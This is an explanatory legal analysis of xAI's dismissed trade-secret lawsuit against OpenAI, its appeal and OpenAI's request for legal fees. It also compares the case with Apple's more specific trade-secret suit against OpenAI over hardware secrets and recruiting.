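The request had some logic, because a party to a federal lawsuit can subpoena documents and testimony from outsiders. Whether Li disclosed secrets to OpenAI bears on his own liability, so xAI could have subpoenaed OpenAI's records of the presentation in the Li case. Belanger had noted in February that the case might give xAI more evidence.

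But the request also weakened xAI's position. xAI was in effect admitting that it did not yet have the facts it wanted six months to look for. Lin could reasonably conclude that another complaint filed that summer would fail like the last one.

xAI had also had a long time to pursue Li. The restraining order that the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 2 September 2025 permitted expedited discovery, meaning that xAI could seek evidence from him earlier than usual. That was 22 days before it sued OpenAI and more than nine months before the June ruling. If xAI believed that Li's case would reveal what OpenAI had done, it could have waited for some of that evidence before opening a second case.

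### Evidence in other people's hands

Li's case may not have been as useful as that timetable suggests, because neither Li nor OpenAI's employees had much reason to help xAI.

Li cooperated at first, according to Bloomberg Law's summary of the complaint. He handed over devices and, on 18 August 2025, authorised xAI to search them. But xAI alleged that he had changed the password to a critical account a week earlier, which defeated the purpose of the authorisation, and that he had not disclosed other accounts.

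By September, Li also faced a possible criminal case. At the hearing on the restraining order, his lawyer warned that parts of the order could conflict with his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. Complying with other parts might have required electronic devices that had been seized from him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Even if the court held Li's silence against him, it would be much harder to hold it against OpenAI, which cannot make him speak.

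xAI might have obtained evidence from OpenAI directly while OpenAI's motion to dismiss the first amended complaint was pending, because such a motion does not automatically suspend discovery in federal court. In January 2026, however, Lin said she was leaning towards pausing discovery until she had heard the motion, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026).

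Investigating before suing might not have solved this problem. Beck Reed Riden advises trade-secret owners to have forensic experts study a competitor's products, papers and patent filings first. That is sensible advice for a claim that the competitor used a secret, but it would have helped xAI much less with its claim about the interview, because a conversation leaves no evidence in a product unless somebody acts on what they heard.

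xAI did have other places to look. It had questioned Li in two meetings in August 2025, when it could have asked him about his dealings with OpenAI. It could also have asked current employees whether they had interviewed at OpenAI and what the interviewers had wanted to know. A pattern of questions about Grok's unpublished methods would have been far more useful than the timing of Li's job offer.

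A plaintiff in xAI's position has some leeway to sue before it has all the facts. Rule 11 of the federal rules requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing, but it lets them allege facts that will probably be supported after further investigation or discovery, as long as they identify them as such. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the Ninth Circuit also allowed a plaintiff to allege facts on "information and belief" when only the defendant was likely to know them.

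xAI still needed some factual basis for its belief, so it could not simply assert that OpenAI's interviewers had asked for Grok 4's training methods and then use discovery to find out whether they had.

### Why the evidence problem did not win more time

Letting xAI proceed because OpenAI held the evidence would have largely defeated the purpose of the plausibility test, since defendants nearly always know more about their own conduct than plaintiffs do. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff who has only conclusions cannot "unlock the doors of discovery." The test is meant to stop plaintiffs from suing first and investigating afterwards, though it will sometimes end a claim that discovery would have proved.

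That concern is especially serious between competitors. To investigate whether OpenAI had used its methods, xAI might have demanded OpenAI's training code and experiment records, which contain OpenAI's own secrets. A plaintiff could read a competitor's files and then claim to have invented whatever it found there. Beck Reed Riden quotes Professor John Villasenor's warning that a plaintiff cannot say of a competitor's algorithm that "whatever it is doing, it is our trade secret".

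Lin was aware of this risk. According to the Daily Journal, she planned to set a deadline after which xAI could not claim additional trade secrets, a technique she had seen in patent lawsuits. The deadline would have limited the risk if discovery had gone ahead, so the risk alone did not justify denying xAI discovery, but it helps explain why a judge would want a plausible claim first.

xAI had also chosen when to sue. The DTSA gives a company three years from the time it discovers misappropriation, or should have discovered it. xAI learned of Li's copying in August 2025, so it probably had until at least August 2028 to sue OpenAI. It filed after about six weeks.

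Waiting would also have been risky. If OpenAI had xAI's methods, it could have used them in the meantime, and the records of that use might have disappeared. Beck Reed Riden points out that internal engineering records are often both the best evidence in such cases and the evidence defendants have most reason to destroy. But the firm recommends formally demanding that a competitor preserve its records, which a company can do without suing. xAI could also have used its case against Li to try to stop the secrets from spreading.

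These considerations make Lin's March decision easy to defend. A six-month pause would have kept OpenAI in a lawsuit with no valid complaint while xAI looked for a reason to sue it. The June decision is harder to defend, because Lin could have dismissed the lawsuit without prejudice. That would have ended it but let xAI sue again if Li's case produced a damaging message or document. OpenAI would have faced the threat of another lawsuit for perhaps two more years, but it would have had to answer one only if xAI found something.

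OpenAI could fairly reply that it had already filed three motions to dismiss and deserved an end to the dispute. *Foman* does not require a judge to keep a claim open indefinitely in case evidence turns up. Lin's refusal was reasonable, mainly because xAI had failed to fill a gap it had known about for months. But xAI lost the chance to benefit if its suspicions later proved correct.

### What the dismissal covers

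Because Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, xAI could not add a few details and sue again over Li's presentation. If OpenAI used xAI's methods in a future model, xAI might argue that this was a new wrong, but OpenAI would probably answer that it was the same claim.

Rule 60 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also provides a narrow way to reopen a final judgment when new evidence emerges that the losing side could not have found in time with reasonable diligence. xAI would have to ask within a year of the judgment. It would also have to persuade Lin, who had twice told it that it should have investigated sooner, that it had been diligent.

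The dismissal does not affect xAI's separate case against Li, because he was not a defendant in the OpenAI lawsuit and the claims against him do not depend on what OpenAI knew. xAI accuses him of breaking his secrecy agreement and misappropriating trade secrets, and has asked for a jury trial. If xAI proves that he took its source code without permission, it could win even if nobody at OpenAI saw the code.

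Both that lawsuit and the FBI investigation were still under way in June 2026, according to heise online. No outcome in either had been widely reported by early December.

In an October 2025 analysis that Beck Reed Riden reproduces, Tishler suggested that a successful criminal case against Li would give xAI "a government-backed record that its trade secrets were stolen". The main question in the OpenAI lawsuit would then become what OpenAI knew and when. Such a record would have been valuable at a trial, where xAI would have had to prove the theft. It would have helped much less with the complaint that Lin dismissed, because she had already assumed that xAI's allegations against Li were true. A criminal case would change the result only if it revealed something about OpenAI's own conduct.

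## The appeal, the fee request and Apple's lawsuit

An appeal was xAI's main remaining way to revive its claims against OpenAI. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI filed notice on 13 July 2026, four weeks after Lin's ruling. Hours later, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Apple had sued OpenAI three days earlier in the same federal district, and its allegations were far more specific than xAI's.

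### What the Ninth Circuit will review

Three Ninth Circuit judges normally decide an appeal. They review a dismissal *de novo*, which means they decide for themselves whether the complaint is plausible, without deferring to the trial judge. Like Lin, they must assume that xAI's factual allegations are true. This gives xAI a real chance, because judges often disagree about plausibility. The same court revived Dion Starr's claim against the Los Angeles sheriff by two votes to one. The judges will look mainly at the amended complaint xAI filed in March 2026, because it replaced the earlier version.

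Lin's refusal to let xAI amend its complaint again is harder to overturn. The Ninth Circuit reverses such a decision only if the trial judge abused her discretion, which it treats as especially broad when the plaintiff has already amended. But it considers afresh whether another complaint would have been futile. The judges will want to know what xAI would add, and Lin had refused xAI the six months it wanted to find out.

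xAI filed its opening brief on 24 August. As MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) summarises it, xAI accuses OpenAI of a coordinated campaign to poach its engineers and acquire trade secrets through them. It argues that Lin misapplied the DTSA and improperly discounted corroborating allegations from former xAI employees. Her decision, in the brief's words, sets "an impossibly high bar" for trade-secret complaints and supplies "a roadmap for bad actors to evade liability".

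The reference to a campaign repeats the broader theory that Lin rejected in February, when she found that a cluster of departures did not show what OpenAI had done. The former employees' accounts could matter more, depending on what they said. If one of them had described an OpenAI interviewer asking for Grok's unpublished training methods, Lin would have had to accept that as true, and it would have been directly relevant to inducement. An account of how much Li knew, or of how secret xAI kept its methods, would not have shown inducement.

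The "roadmap" argument has some merit, but it is limited because an employer that hears a secret still becomes liable if it asks for more or uses what it heard.

### Why xAI has to overturn more than one ruling

Lin rejected the claim about Li's alleged presentation on two grounds, lack of knowledge and passive receipt, each sufficient on its own. To revive the claim, xAI would have to persuade the Ninth Circuit both that a company can acquire a trade secret just by listening and that OpenAI's engineers had reason, such as the word "confidential", to recognise that they were hearing one.

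xAI could get past both obstacles by winning on inducement. Suppose the judges conclude that OpenAI, knowing it was behind in reinforcement learning, plausibly encouraged Li to reveal how xAI trained Grok 4. OpenAI would then have sought the secret, so it would not have been a passive recipient. It would also be hard for a company to encourage a breach of secrecy without having reason to know that one had occurred. This is probably xAI's best route, but the judges would have to find something more than an ordinary interview question in the complaint.

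The appeal may not resolve whether acquisition requires active conduct, the ground that other employers care much more about. An appeals court can uphold a dismissal for any reason that the record supports without discussing the others, so the judges could decide only that the slide did not show knowledge. A published Ninth Circuit opinion on active conduct would bind federal trial judges in California and eight other western states, whereas an unpublished decision about the slide would leave the law unchanged. No decision on the appeal had emerged by early December 2026.

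### The request for $1,041,859.90

In American courts, each side usually pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. The DTSA makes an exception in 18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(3)(D), which lets a judge award reasonable fees to a defendant that defeats a claim made in bad faith. Circumstantial evidence can prove bad faith. A plaintiff can recover fees under the same provision if it proves that the defendant misappropriated its secrets wilfully and maliciously.

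OpenAI had begun making the case for its fee request in its October 2025 answer to the lawsuit. The last of its fourteen defences was that xAI's claims were "frivolous, unreasonable, and brought in bad faith", according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site.

The motion asks for $1,041,859.90. According to Tishler's post for Beck Reed Riden, OpenAI calls this a conservative share of what it spent, because it left out several people who worked on the case and all of OpenAI's investigation before the lawsuit. The partners representing OpenAI charged up to $1,573 an hour. At that rate, the request would cover about 660 hours of work on a case that included three motions to dismiss.

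OpenAI also relies on a similar fee provision in CUTSA, California's trade-secret law. This basis is less obvious because xAI never sued under CUTSA.

### The two parts of bad faith

The test comes from California law, which federal judges in the state also use for DTSA claims. In *Gemini Aluminum v. California Custom Shapes* (2002), a California appeal court required a defendant to show that the claim was objectively specious and that the plaintiff brought or maintained it in subjective bad faith. A specious claim looks reasonable but has no evidence behind it. A defendant can show subjective bad faith with evidence that the plaintiff knew its claim had no merit, or sued for an improper purpose such as harassing a competitor.

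Tishler reports that, on the first part of the test, OpenAI quotes Lin's conclusion that xAI had described, at most, passive receipt. That conclusion is a good reason to dismiss a complaint but a weaker reason to call it specious, because a lawyer could honestly have argued for a broader meaning of "acquisition" than the one Lin adopted. Lin was also judging allegations, while the test concerns evidence.

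OpenAI can answer the last point, because xAI's conduct suggested that it lacked evidence against OpenAI. After the February dismissal, xAI asked for time to look for evidence. The motion quotes Lin's reply that a plaintiff must investigate "before filing suit, not after". xAI then filed another complaint without having found that evidence.

On the second part, OpenAI focuses on why xAI sued. It says xAI sued instead of answering letters in which OpenAI explained that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Musk then posted about the lawsuit before xAI had served it or given OpenAI's lawyers a copy. In its motion, OpenAI presents this as a sign that xAI cared more about the public message than the litigation. OpenAI argues that xAI's real aim was to discourage employees from leaving, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).

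The post on X proves little, because a company that sincerely believes a competitor stole from it may be just as eager to tell the public as one that is bluffing. The unanswered letters are better evidence, though a company might reasonably hesitate to tell a suspected thief how much it knows. A wish to frighten employees would be an improper purpose if OpenAI could prove it, but so far the allegation seems to rest on inference, much as xAI's claim of inducement did.

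xAI can also point to real grounds for suspicion. Two engineers who had copied source code were on their way to the same competitor, and Lin herself had restricted Li's work. xAI was wrong to think that this was enough to sue OpenAI, but it did not invent the copying.

*FLIR Systems v. Parrish* (2009) involved a stronger fee request. FLIR, which makes infrared cameras, sued two former employees whose plan for a competing business had already collapsed. Its case depended largely on the fear that they would misuse its secrets in future, a theory close to the inevitable disclosure doctrine that California rejects. The trial judge found that FLIR had sued to stop a potential competitor and awarded the two men about $1.6 million in fees and costs. A California appeal court upheld the award. The judge in that case had heard the evidence at a trial, while Lin has seen complaints, briefs and some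 correspondence.

### Why two dismissals do not settle the question

A complaint can fail without any dishonesty if the plaintiff lacks facts, misunderstands the law or has lawyers who chose a poor theory. If losing a motion to dismiss proved bad faith, the DTSA's exception would replace the usual rule, and a company with a sound but hard-to-prove claim would risk a large legal bill for filing it. *The Next Web* likewise describes the bad-faith standard as considerably higher than being wrong twice before the same judge.

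The second dismissal also hurts xAI less than it might seem, because Lin gave xAI permission in February to file a new complaint. That makes it hard to treat the filing alone as an abuse, so OpenAI has to argue that xAI used the permission to repeat a theory it already knew was baseless. But xAI had changed its case, shifting its focus from the copied source code to the interview, although Lin dismissed the new complaint too.

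There is a respectable argument for making xAI pay OpenAI's legal fees. Tishler cites figures from the legal data company Lex Machina showing that plaintiffs filed a record 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20 per cent more than in 2024. A lawsuit can deter engineers from changing jobs even if the plaintiff loses, and dismissal alone does not compensate the competitor for two rounds of legal work. Lin could address that concern with a smaller award covering only the period after February, when xAI knew exactly what was missing from its complaint.

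OpenAI's fee request still looks weaker than the ruling it relies on. OpenAI can fairly argue that xAI lacked evidence against it, but it has much less evidence that xAI knew the claim was baseless or did not care whether it was.

The appeal does not stop Lin from deciding the motion, though she could wait for the result. If the Ninth Circuit revives xAI's claim, OpenAI will no longer be the winning party, and it would be hard to call the claim specious when three judges consider it plausible. It is unclear how xAI answered the motion or whether Lin has ruled on it.

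### What Apple alleges

Apple's complaint of 10 July 2026 alleges that OpenAI used stolen information to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (quoted in Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). At the time, OpenAI was developing consumer devices and had bought io Products, a startup associated with the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.4 billion.

Apple sued OpenAI, io and two former Apple employees, Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* reported. Tang Tan spent 24 years at Apple, most recently in charge of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Chang Liu was an electrical engineer at Apple for eight years before he joined OpenAI. The complaint contains a separate DTSA claim against Tan, Liu, OpenAI and io, and breach-of-contract claims against Tan and Liu.

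Tishler wrote that the complaint reads as if its drafters had kept Lin's order open beside them. The two cases differ on each point that troubled her:

| Issue | What xAI alleged | What Apple alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement | OpenAI asked Li to present his earlier work | Tan told candidates to bring parts and prototypes |
| Knowledge | Li's slides carried the words "confidential material" | Tan and colleagues circulated an internal Apple document about departing employees |
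| Acquisition | OpenAI's engineers heard what Li presented | Liu downloaded files from Apple's network while working for OpenAI |
| Use | No specific act | A supplier carried out Apple's metal-finishing technique for OpenAI or io |

On inducement, Apple alleges that Tan made requests a candidate could hardly satisfy without breaking a promise. He allegedly used Apple's internal codenames to ask about its plans for unreleased products. He also allegedly told candidates to bring "actual parts", such as batteries and logic boards, along with design files and prototypes, for "show and tell". One candidate allegedly replied that he "didn't even know we could take those from the office". If Tan read that message, he should have realized that the candidate was unsure whether Apple allowed it.

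Some of these objects may not contain secrets. Anyone can buy an iPhone and take it apart, and the DTSA expressly permits reverse engineering, so a battery from a phone already on sale would be weak evidence. A prototype of an unreleased device is much stronger evidence, especially when the person asking for it knows the project's codename.

Apple's main evidence of knowledge also involves a label, the words "Need to Know" on an internal document that Apple wrote for its managers about its security checks on departing employees. Tan and his colleagues allegedly sent the document to recruits before the recruits resigned, so that they would know what Apple would look for. The document refers to the agreements that bind Apple's employees, and Apple argues that its circulation would "foreclose any defense of ignorance".

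That goes a little too far, because a person can know that Apple's employees have promised secrecy without knowing that a particular component is a trade secret. But nobody could mistake the document for OpenAI's, whereas Li's listeners might have misunderstood his slide. Tan had also spent more than two decades at Apple and would have known which parts of its work it guarded most closely. His senior position should make it easier to attribute his knowledge to OpenAI.

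Apple alleges that Liu actively took its files, which rules out an argument about passive listening. He allegedly kept an Apple laptop after he left, exploited a flaw in the login system to reach shared folders, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. According to the complaint, he told a colleague still at Apple that he could get in, adding "so funny", and advised her how to copy files without attracting the security team's attention.

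Apple must still connect Liu's conduct to OpenAI. Liu already worked at OpenAI when he allegedly took the files, so Apple doesn't face the obstacle that xAI faced with Li. But if Davila, the judge in Apple's case, follows the rule on employer liability that Lin used in February, Apple will need facts suggesting that Liu used the files in his work, at least partly for OpenAI's benefit.

To support its claim that OpenAI used its trade secrets, Apple alleges that OpenAI, directly or through io, had one of Apple's trusted suppliers perform a proprietary metal-finishing technique and misled the supplier into believing that Apple had agreed. A similar allegation would be difficult to make about a language model. A supplier is an outside witness, and it works on physical objects that an expert can examine. If OpenAI's researchers had used xAI's training methods, they could have done so without involving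 anyone outside the company.

Much of the difference between the two complaints comes from what each company knew, though Tishler gives a good deal of credit to Apple's drafting. xAI could see what its engineers had copied from its own systems but not what OpenAI had asked of them, and more careful drafting could not have supplied that information.

### OpenAI's response and the October orders

OpenAI said it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", *The Next Web* reported. According to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), OpenAI also said it knew of no evidence that the complaint had merit, and the defendants agreed to a forensic inspection.

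In August, OpenAI moved to dismiss Apple's lawsuit. According to *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, OpenAI argued that Apple had neither shown that it owned "a protectable trade secret" nor plausibly alleged that any defendant misappropriated one. The first argument could remove weak alleged secrets from the case, such as components that Apple had already put on sale. The second is much harder to make than it was against xAI.

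Tishler thinks OpenAI's best authority is *Hooked Media Group v. Apple*, the 2020 decision in which Apple successfully defended its freedom to hire people who knew a competitor's business. Apple's complaint mentions that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, and *Hooked* is a good answer to any suggestion that this number is suspicious in itself. The case does not help OpenAI answer the allegations about a prototype in a candidate's bag or a download from Apple's network.

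In August, Apple told the court it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

On 13 October Judge Edward J. Davila granted part of Apple's request for early discovery. He ordered the defendants to answer a limited set of requests for records and allowed Apple to question three individuals, as well as representatives of OpenAI and io, under oath. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) stresses that the order did not decide whether Apple's claims were true. Davila did, however, call some of Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Apple won access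 to OpenAI's records about three months after suing, whereas xAI never obtained a ruling that its claim against OpenAI could go ahead.

By 15 October Davila had also said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, as Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reported. A plaintiff usually needs evidence to win an injunction this early, which is more than it needs to survive a motion to dismiss. His remark was not a ruling, and it is unclear whether he later granted the injunction or how he ruled on OpenAI's motion. Later that month he ordered OpenAI to hand over more details about its employees' devices and its recruitment practices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

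Davila sits in the same district as Lin but does not have to follow her ruling. He could let Apple's claims proceed without disagreeing with her, because Apple alleges requests, unauthorised access and use, while xAI alleged a conversation. It is unclear whether he or any other judge has relied on her June order.

OpenAI may soon have reason to want a broader reading of the law. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that on 14 October OpenAI alleged that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, the article says. If OpenAI files them, Apple could respond with the argument that OpenAI used against xAI. Under Lin's reading, OpenAI would have to allege that Apple sought or used the files, not merely that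 a new employee brought them.
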